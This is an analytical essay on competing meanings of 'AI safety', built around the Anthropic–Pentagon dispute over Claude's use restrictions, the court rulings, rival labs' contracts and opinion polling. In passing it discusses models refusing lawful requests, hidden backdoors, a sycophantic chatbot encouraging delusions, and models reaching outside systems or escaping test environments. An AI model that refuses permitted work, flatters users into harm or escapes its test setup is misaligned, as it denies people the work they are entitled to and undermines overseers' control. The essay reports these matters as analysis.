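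The comparison works less well once the army depends on the ship. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and it may not have that long in a war. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* quotes Joel Thayer, who filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington, objecting to a company becoming embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Heidy Khlaaf, a critic of the Pentagon's AI plans, expresses a related worry in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that companies are making decisions about warfare that properly belong to states.

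Michael also says that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. This is his best evidence for a veto, because a commander facing incoming missiles can't wait for Anthropic to answer the phone. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, and the phone call was an offer to relax that policy. Even so, a procedure that works only when there is time to spare suits a weapon poorly, and Anthropic would have done better to settle the exceptions in advance.

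Anthropic also builds policies into its models. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how the company trains Claude to follow a written constitution and refuse certain tasks, such as making biological weapons. But the two restrictions in dispute were contract terms. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's copies of Claude and couldn't see how the Pentagon used those copies.

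The distinction weakens the argument a good deal. Claude would have the same trained-in refusals whether a contract clause was kept or deleted. The government more or less conceded this in California, where its lawyers wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to reflect its moral judgments, whatever the contract said. In that case, the Pentagon would still have had the same worry if Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses" on 27 February.

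There is little evidence of actual failures. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude refused some of its requests. The CDC was using the commercial model, which has stricter safeguards than the government one, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In Michael's other example, during a military operation abroad, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

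A commander might still find the question alarming, because a supplier that asks about one operation may object to the next. But a known limit doesn't make a tool unreliable. Officers can plan around a radio's ten-kilometre range. A radio that cut out at random would be much worse, even if it cut out less often. Anthropic had put its two restrictions in writing, so officers could plan around them too. Michael's argument applies better to unpredicted refusals, which every company's models sometimes produce.

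### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

In his memorandum, Michael also raised concerns other than refusals. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model could "drift" as Anthropic fed it new data, and that it might contain hidden backdoors.

Anthropic answered that it has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'", and the government produced no evidence to the contrary. In Judge Lin's account, Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, and after that Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's requests, alter the model or shut it down. The model doesn't learn from use or change by itself. Like any fixed model, it can become less accurate as an enemy changes tactics. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before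 anyone uses it in operations.

The government backed away from the claim about backdoors. It also conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Its only remaining argument concerned what its lawyers called trust.

The D.C. Circuit's majority made a stronger argument for the concern. Even without a switch, Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". An army that keeps an old model to avoid surprises in a new one will fall behind, so it eventually has to accept whatever the supplier has trained.

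Testing helps with this, but perhaps less than Anthropic implies. If a new version refuses one kind of lawful request, and that kind makes up one in 5,000 of the army's requests, a test with 1,000 typical requests would miss the problem about 82% of the time. Testers could do better by concentrating on subjects where refusals are likely, but they have to guess which those are.

So the Pentagon has a real problem with new versions of a model. It would have the same problem with OpenAI's or Google's models, and a contract that permits every lawful use would not help solve it.

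Anthropic's lack of access also means that the restrictions depended on the Pentagon keeping its word, since the Pentagon could have ignored them without Anthropic finding out. Amodei told Bloomberg that he didn't know whether Claude had played a part in the strike on the Iranian school, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Anthropic had no way to turn Claude off, so it could neither endanger troops nor protect anyone by doing so.

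### Accurate, available and obedient

Suppose a patrol under fire asks a model which of four buildings the shots are coming from. The model might be inaccurate and name the wrong building. It might be unavailable because the supplier has cut off the service. Or it might be disobedient and decline to answer because the answer would help to kill somebody. The soldiers could fairly call the model unreliable in all three cases, but each problem needs a different remedy.

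| What "reliable" means | Who raised it in the dispute | How to check it | What an "all lawful uses" clause changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Anthropic, about autonomous weapons | Compare the model's answers with known targets | Nothing |
| Available | Michael, about a supplier disabling the model | Find out who controls the running copy | Removes one contractual reason for withdrawing service |
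| Obedient | Michael, about built-in policies | Count refusals of lawful requests | Permits the use, but leaves trained refusals in place |

Anthropic and the Pentagon could therefore both claim to be defending the troops. Amodei was afraid that Claude would fire at the wrong people, while Michael was afraid that it wouldn't fire. Solving one problem doesn't solve the other, because a model that follows every order can still misidentify a target and destroy the wrong house, and an accurate model doesn't help a patrol if it won't respond.

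Obedience and accuracy can also conflict. Suppose the model answers 100 such requests and gets 90 right. Its developer then trains it to decline when it is unsure, and it declines 15 of the 100, including 8 of the 10 it would have got wrong. Wrong answers fall from 10 to 2, so the patrols will hit far fewer wrong buildings. But 7 patrols lose a correct answer, and by a simple count of refusals the model has become less reliable. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens to a patrol that gets no answer.

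The Pentagon accepts this kind of disobedience in Directive 3000.09, which sometimes requires an autonomous weapon to break off an attack or seek an operator's input. Michael objects to a model that declines because its maker disapproves. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because a soldier may be unable to tell whether a refusal was caused by doubt or by policy.

The government did more than Anthropic to interrupt the Pentagon's and other agencies' access to Claude. Before the ban, Amodei offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers, and he later offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition. Trump's order made civilian agencies drop the model within days. The armed forces kept using it in the campaign against Iran, the *Wall Street Journal* reported. In fairness to the Pentagon, a customer that leaves on its own timetable is better off than one whose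 supplier withdraws, and Trump's June memorandum tries to prevent such withdrawals.

### Why two courts reached different results

Congress wrote the two statutes for different purposes, and their definitions of a supply-chain risk differ in a few important words.

| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 law on federal purchasing |
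| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Acts covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or to "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

To use the statute at issue in the California case, the government had to treat an American company as something like a hostile saboteur. Judge Lin held that Anthropic didn't fit the definition. The Pentagon's behaviour made the accusation hard to believe. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". In April, officials were discussing with Anthropic how the government could use the company's new Mythos model. The statute allows an exclusion only if milder measures are not reasonably available, and Judge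 Lin found nothing in the record showing which ones the Pentagon had considered. She stressed that the Pentagon remains free to choose another supplier.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the broader statute to cover even a supplier with no ill will. They reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse tasks, and so denies the Pentagon some of the product's functions. Bot Mutiny quotes their statement that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower statute. On the question of milder measures, it accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

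Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that the word "manipulate" means something deliberately subversive and deceptive, because it comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions. In her view, Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat.

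The wording gives the majority some support, since Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item on the list, and a company could extract data without malice. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words point to different threats. Henderson's reading also accounts better for reliability, because it separates a hidden restriction, which can surprise a commander, from one written into a contract, which gives the commander time to find another tool. The majority's reading treats the two alike. It also seems to cover every AI company that trains its models to refuse any requests, which includes all the leading ones. The government doesn't have to exclude them all, but it could threaten to. Anthropic means roughly this by "virtually unchecked power" in its petition,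 which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes.

Both courts asked whether the government had punished Anthropic for its public advocacy, and they interpreted the same events in opposite ways. The different statutes therefore don't explain their disagreement on free speech. The D.C. Circuit's majority pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon had given it a contract, tried to expand the relationship, and acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. Henderson did not reach the question, because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

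Judge Lin noted that the restrictions, too, had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. The difference by February was that the argument was in the newspapers. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.

Anthropic refused the term and criticised the Pentagon in public on the same day, so the timing doesn't show which of the two prompted the government's response. Hegseth had set his deadline two days earlier and tied it to the contract, which supports the majority's view. But he could have answered a refusal by ending the contract. Forbidding every military contractor to do any business with Anthropic, even unrelated business, looks much more like punishment. Judge Lin was reviewing that order, Trump's order and a designation, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only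 the exclusion from the supply chain, so both may have been right about the measures before them.

The courts also disagreed about procedure. Judge Lin held that the government should have heard Anthropic before acting. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon's need to move quickly justified hearing the company afterwards. It also held that Anthropic had lost nothing by the delay, since Hegseth considered its objections and rejected them on 3 June.

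### What neither court decided about safety

Neither court decided whether Claude is accurate enough to control a weapon. Amodei's claim that it isn't went largely unchallenged. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" at the February meeting and did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure. The Pentagon argued that it should judge whether the model was ready for autonomous weapons, but it never argued that the model was ready.

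The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion that using Claude posed a risk, but it did not find that Claude had failed in combat either. Ample support is a lower standard than proof that the risk was large or that Claude was worse than the alternatives. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions are fair, but they apply equally to the models that replaced Claude. An engineer would want to compare how often each model refuses lawful orders and how often it picks the wrong target, but neither ruling was based on such a comparison.

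The judges also did not decide whether a democracy should use AI to watch its own population, or whether a supplier's restrictions make war less harmful to civilians. The Pentagon will still be able to buy from other suppliers if the full D.C. Circuit rehears the case and Anthropic wins, and a loss for Anthropic will not show that its restrictions were dangerous.

### The terms other companies accepted

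The Intercept sued for copies of the Pentagon's AI contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed similar agreements, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". All four agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and to forecast the risks of their own future models. Khlaaf objects that this is a conflict of interest.

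The shared text also covers refining models for "autonomous systems". The Cambridge researcher Sophia Goodfriend thinks this casts doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI later announced. The wording looks awkward for Anthropic, though "autonomous systems" can include supply trucks as well as weapons.

The companies took different positions on the later agreements for classified networks. OpenAI signed its agreement on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has described the deal as "definitely rushed". OpenAI says the contract forbids using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept reads the deal as allowing whatever the government considers legal.

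Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains how the two companies' terms differ. Anthropic wanted to ban two uses whether or not they were legal. OpenAI opposes much the same uses, but it accepted "all lawful purposes", and its limits follow existing law and Pentagon policy. If the government can legally buy the location records of every phone in Ohio, Anthropic's terms would still have barred it from using Claude to profile the residents with them, while OpenAI's terms might not prevent similar use of its models. The Pentagon is also reportedly rewriting Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, so any OpenAI limit that depends on the directive could loosen without a new agreement.

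The Pentagon reached an agreement with Google in late April. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that it permits "all lawful use" on classified networks and is said to be more permissive than OpenAI's agreement. In early May, according to DW, the Pentagon announced agreements for "lawful operational use" with seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

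| Company | Terms for classified use | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused "all lawful uses" without two explicit bans | Its statements, and emails quoted in court |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes", with three limits that OpenAI says are in the contract | The amendment of 27 February, with its section on oversight blacked out |
| Google | "All lawful use" | Only the earlier agreements for prototypes |
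| xAI | "Lawful operational use", through SpaceX | Only the earlier agreements for prototypes |

The released papers from Google and xAI contain no section on oversight, but this doesn't show that OpenAI got better terms. Such a section would probably be in Google's and xAI's classified agreements, which the government has not yet released. OpenAI's amendment also lets the company station engineers with military commands. These engineers might notice misuse that Anthropic could never have seen from outside, or they might just help the work go faster.

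In one version of its contract with OpenAI, the Pentagon asked directly for obedience, describing "mission models" designed for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the final version, then retracted this. The Pentagon now also says that no active contract with OpenAI includes the phrase.

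The request is understandable, since a model tuned for the public refuses too often for a soldier's needs. But a developer can reach a low refusal rate by removing safeguards altogether, which Khlaaf suspects is what the phrase meant. A contract could prevent this by specifying which refusals to remove and how many wrong answers the Pentagon will tolerate in exchange. The draft placed the phrase under a heading about testing and refining the models. The amendment for classified networks has the same heading, but all the text beneath it is redacted, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's models have to meet any standard of accuracy.

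## How public debate favours one meaning or the other

Voters hear about AI safety through speeches, headlines, lawsuits and their own experience with chatbots, and few will ever read a usage policy or a safety case. How they understand the phrase affects what they ask politicians to do. Those who think it means restraint will want a law that slows AI companies down, while those who think it means dependable performance will want one that stops products from hurting their users.

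Slogans, politicians, scandals, lawsuits, campaigns and big customers might all push the public toward one meaning of "AI safety", but the evidence that they do is uneven. Researchers can show that a word changes people's answers by randomly assigning which word each person sees. Comparing opinion before and after an event gives only a correlation, and many confident claims about slogans rest on neither kind of evidence.

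### What pollsters ask

Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% of registered American voters favour candidates who back stricter AI rules. Quinnipiac published the survey on 29 September, five weeks before the midterm elections, under a headline that refers to "Stricter AI Guardrails". The press uses "guardrails" for all sorts of safeguards, so the 71% could include both a parent who wants chatbots to stop giving teenagers dangerous advice and an activist who wants to halt the training of larger models.

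Other questions about regulation are just as open. *Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of poll results from the non-profit Voice of the People, includes a question that the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked in April 2025. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll on how urgent regulation is, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* covers whether the government has done enough. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, includes a more specific question.

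Some pollsters ask about speed instead. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the AP-NORC Center, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave adults four options for the pace of development.

| Pollster and date | Who answered | Wording | Result | Sense of safety it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
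| University of Massachusetts Amherst, April 2025 | US adults | AI "should be strictly regulated by the government" | 58% agree, 17% disagree | Either |
| Demand Progress, October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Must companies "prove their systems are safe" before release? | 76% yes, 12% no | Both |
| Fox News, 15–18 May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | How urgent is it for the government to address AI regulation? | 40% extremely, 37% very | Either |
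| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026 | National sample | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 65% | Either |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 29 September 2026 | Registered voters | Prefer candidates who support "stricter AI guardrails" (from the headline) | 71% | Either |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026 | Adults | Independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose | Both |
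| Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026 | Adults | What should companies do about the pace of development? | 30% stop until safety "can be evaluated", 47% slow down | Restraint |
| AP-NORC, 8 October 2026 | National sample | AI is developing "too fast" | 64% | Restraint |

None of these questions is about how often a system may fail. Demand Progress's question comes nearest to the engineers' meaning, since a company could prove a system safe only with evidence about how it performs. But a rule against releasing the system before that proof exists is a restraint. In the published results, the question follows one about whether people could use AI to develop biological or nuclear weapons. If people answered in that order, many were probably thinking about weapons rather than wrong answers. Fox News publishes its own polls with a warning that the wording and order of questions can influence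 the results.

The figures of 58% in April 2025 and 71% in September 2026 can't be used to show growing demand for restraint, because they come from different questions. The earlier question was about strict government regulation and included a "neither agree nor disagree" option, which 24% chose. The later one was about candidates.

### How the alternative changes the answer

The share of people who want a ban depends heavily on what else they can choose. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The institute, an advocacy group, asked them to choose between no regulation and a ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe. The ban was chosen by 63%, and no regulation by 17%. When the alternative was mandatory safety and security standards, support for the ban fell to 21%, and 66% chose the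 standards.

A campaigner could therefore truthfully announce that 63% of voters want a ban, or that only 21% do. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. This is also a restraint on building, but the institute asked only whether people agreed, and people often agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they don't have to give anything up.

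The institute concludes that most voters want AI deployed safely, with neither a ban nor a free-for-all. That's a fair reading, but the standards in the question were meant to keep AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control, so voters who chose them over a ban were not choosing dependable performance over restraint. No option mentioned bad medical advice from chatbots, even for voters who consider that the main problem.

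Questions about military AI are similarly ambiguous. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found more concern than excitement about AI, including about its use by the military. People might be concerned that a model will target the wrong house, or they might object to machines choosing targets at all, however accurate they are.

A poll question about the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon would be even easier to slant. Asking "Should a company be able to stop the government from using its AI for mass surveillance?" makes people think about restraint, while asking "Should troops have to depend on AI that might refuse a lawful order?" makes them think about reliability. Someone could sensibly answer yes to the first and no to the second, and each side could then claim that the public agreed with it.

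### Whether the word itself matters

The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Two of the questions roughly compare "safety" with "security". Overall, 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release, while 59% supported national-security testing by the federal government. Safety testing had 72% support among both Republicans and Democrats, while national-security testing had 65% among Republicans and 56% among Democrats. Officials who replaced "safety" with "security" in the names of government institutes may have pleased other politicians, but there is no sign in these figures that Republican voters needed the change.

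These results are not experimental evidence, though. The institute does not say it assigned the wordings to people at random, and the two questions differ in more than one word, such as the first question's specification that the tests would be mandatory.

A better test would show three random groups the same sentence, such as "The government should make AI companies meet strict safety standards", but replace "safety" with "security" for one group and "reliability" for another. If about 65% of people agreed, researchers would need roughly 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. With the institute's 1,007 voters split three ways, the test would reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more.

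Experiments on related subjects suggest that such differences are possible. In *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011) asked Americans whether the phenomenon was real, using one of the two names at random. Among Republicans, 44% said that "global warming" was real and 60% said that "climate change" was. The name made no difference among Democrats. In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, Langer and colleagues (2022) found that the name of an automated decision system affected how complex people thought it was and how much they trusted it. That finding is a reason to take the federal change from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" seriously. But neither experiment compared "safety" with "reliability", and the effect of a name can depend on who has been using it and for how long.

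Newspapers and websites may influence which meaning people learn, and a single article can contain both. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* covers restraint when it reports that three of Anthropic's competitors had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified work. It also covers reliability, quoting an unnamed source who worries about a "one in a million chance" that a model does something unpredictable. At Maven's 5,000 targets a day, that would happen about once every 200 days. Researchers would have to classify a large sample of articles to learn which meaning dominates in the press, and they still would not know whether journalists were leading public opinion or following it.

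### Slogans and party leaders

404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of producing "woke AI" and using regulation to force it on the public. In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei responded with evidence about the models, citing a finding by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that Claude Sonnet 3.5 was less politically biased than most other major providers' models.

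Evidence about political bias was a good answer to a complaint about performance. But Elon Musk has also called Anthropic and OpenAI "woke" because of their approaches to safety, according to Axios, and the evidence doesn't address that criticism. A developer could make its model perfectly balanced on tax policy and still keep all its use restrictions. The word "woke" lets a critic object to both political bias and use restrictions.

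The insult "doomer" ties safety to the fear of catastrophe. Quinnipiac's September poll found 73% of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so the insult, taken literally, applies to most adults. Calling a model "too safe for war" makes sense only if safety means refusing to do things, because reliability, such as a missile not exploding in its launcher, is not a drawback in war.

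The people who use these slogans evidently expect them to work, but that doesn't show that the slogans do work. There is better evidence that party leaders can sway opinion. In an experiment for *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Barber and Pope told some Americans that Trump supported a policy. Many Republicans moved toward his supposed position, whether it was liberal or conservative.

On AI, though, Republican voters had not obviously followed their leaders by June 2026. Sixteen months after Vance put AI opportunity ahead of AI safety in his Paris speech, the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between the two, and they preferred a focus on safety review by 69% to 19%. Among both Republicans and Democrats, 72% wanted mandatory safety testing. These results don't rule out an effect from Vance's speech, since support might have been higher without it.

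Leaders may also have more influence later, because many voters have not yet decided which party they trust on AI. In Quinnipiac's survey of voters, 42% thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 29% the Republicans, while 16% gave no opinion, compared with 4% to 6% on the other six issues, such as health care and immigration. The party these undecided voters choose may influence what they think safety requires.

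### Incidents and lawsuits

In the summer of 2026, companies disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, and warnings about rogue agents were widely reported. These events seem to have had little effect on public opinion. In September, 53% of adults told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

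The question about daily life may be a poor measure of fear about rogue agents, since someone can find a chatbot useful and still think a later one might escape. Much else also happened during the six months, so the comparison shows only a correlation. Still, it gives little support to the idea that one frightening story will settle what the public means by "safety".

People can also draw either lesson from the same story. If a model breaks out of a test environment, one person concludes that the company should not have built the model, and another that the company should build a better test environment. After the false tip to the police, Anthropic combined some restraint with work on reliability by suspending internet access while it checked its monitoring.

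Lawsuits may have more lasting effects, because a court has to decide what a company promised. Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to their complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

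The attorneys general are concerned with harm in use, so their complaint falls under safety as dependable performance. Reliability in the narrow sense would not be enough to address it, because a chatbot that agrees with everything a user says may be doing just what its designers rewarded, even though agreeing with a delusional user is dangerous. Some remedies would still be restraints, such as refusing to discuss methods of suicide or keeping young children off the service.

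OpenAI's reply describes what the company has built, but the states' allegations are about what happened to users. Age-specific protections might be the best in the industry and still fail too often. If the case depends on how OpenAI advertised ChatGPT, the court will have to ask what an ordinary parent understood "safe" to mean, and few parents would have thought of the pace of AI research. A ruling on that point could give companies a strong reason to use the word to describe how their products perform, or to stop using it, though this is only a guess for now.

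Other plaintiffs may also bring the catastrophic meaning into court. *AISN #86*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement "yet races to build it first", and that it "is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the center's charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

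*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) applies the restraint sense of "safety" to a company's conduct. It objects to the gap between Anthropic's "safety" branding and its attempt to build advanced AI and consolidate power. The signatories do not claim that Claude gives wrong answers, so a hospital that found Claude more accurate than its own staff would have no reason to disagree with them. They accept that Anthropic's competitors are racing too, but single out Anthropic because it describes itself as the safe one.

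More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November. They include Roman Yampolskiy, who claims to have coined "AI Safety", and leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. He presumably does not think that racing makes a company unsafe, but he can still object to one company gathering too much power. The statement is loose enough for people with different ideas of safety to sign, which makes it an effective petition but weak evidence of what they mean by "safety".

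In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson gave Anthropic's general defence, repeating Amodei's argument about a "race to the top on safety" and saying that the company remains true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. This defence, too, is about how a company behaves, so better test results for Claude would not settle the disagreement between Anthropic and its critics. Anthropic thinks a careful company can do more good by competing at the frontier, while its critics think a careful company would not be racing there.

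The two sides also disagree about who may speak for AI safety. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, praised its "safety-first" culture on the day of the share sale. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told *Fortune* that the company is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

Dario Amodei announced the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model twelve days after the statement appeared. The campaign may have encouraged him to publicise it, but the delay was already due to start in November, so the timing is poor evidence that the signatories changed the company's plans.

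### A viral warning and the Pentagon's reply

In early September Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, posted a warning that people inside the industry believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. The post had more than 150 million views within days, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026).

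The Pentagon's Emil Michael responded at a defence conference on 10 September that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop", and attributed the reaction to "fear of data centers, fear of change". In his view, the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with the government could reduce the harms.

Coxon plainly meant safety as restraint. Michael was arguing against restraint, but the first remedy he mentioned, the market, suits ordinary product failures much better than catastrophes. If an AI system keeps losing a company's invoices, the company notices and switches to another. This works because the customer suffers from the fault, survives it and can switch. It would not work for a disaster that killed everyone, and it works only partly for a targeting error, because the people harmed are not the customer. Cooperation and government engagement might do more, depending on what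 companies and officials agreed to.

In the remarks that Claims Journal quotes, Michael did not offer a different estimate of the danger, and a fear of change doesn't make a warning false. But he did not have to accept Coxon's warning just because it came from an insider, since a claim about what people in the industry believe is weaker than evidence that they are right.

The exchange also shows that Michael appeals to performance on some subjects but not others. In the quarrel over Claude, he had argued that Anthropic's restrictions could make a tool fail in combat. In September, he told reporters that the Pentagon needs software it can use "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way", which is a demand about permission rather than accuracy.

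### Campaigns

About a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on 19 November to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Digital Journal's *'We don't want to die'* (2026). The Team Human campaign wants an international slowdown. Both demands are for restraint, and both are easier to put on a placard than an engineer's demand for lower error rates in a stated setting.

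Industry campaigns have more money. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It favours one national set of AI rules over separate state laws. But the companies are not all on one side. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards.

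The AI Policy Institute's survey suggests why the industry prefers to talk about a national standard. Only 16% of voters would simply bar states from regulating AI, and 20% would let states keep their own rules indefinitely. Another 50% would let states act until Congress passes a law, which leaves room for a campaign for a mild federal law.

It is hard to tell whether any of this spending changes what people mean by safety. A candidate may win because of food prices, and a committee that cares about AI can pay for advertisements about something else. A campaign could measure its effect by showing its advertisements in randomly chosen towns and comparing polls there with polls elsewhere. Without such a test, the claim that the spending has changed the meaning is unsupported.

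### What buyers choose

Michael told reporters that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. Its work on Maven had moved months before. The Pentagon is a very large customer, and its choice favoured suppliers that accept "all lawful uses". But it did not publish a comparison showing that the new models find targets more accurately or refuse fewer orders than Claude did, so the move is evidence of the contract terms it wanted but only weak evidence that the new models work better.

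Hiscott and Hendrycks report that investors bought more than $81 billion of shares in Anthropic's sale, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, although the company had told them that advanced AI might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company also listed its safety stance as a business risk because the stance might provoke "disproportionate regulatory action". Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, reports critics' appeal against the sale, which went ahead the next day.

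Anthropic's reputation for restraint evidently did not stop people from buying its shares, but they may have bought them because Claude writes good software. A bank might likewise choose Claude because it trusts Anthropic's caution, because the model makes fewer mistakes, or because the bank's programmers already like it, and the sales figures would be the same in each case.

Contracts show what buyers want more clearly than sales do, because a buyer has to write down its requirements. A hospital could require that a model miss no more than one dangerous drug interaction in 10,000, and then pay for the test. If large customers routinely did this, suppliers would have to compete on reliability, whether or not politicians and protesters called it safety.
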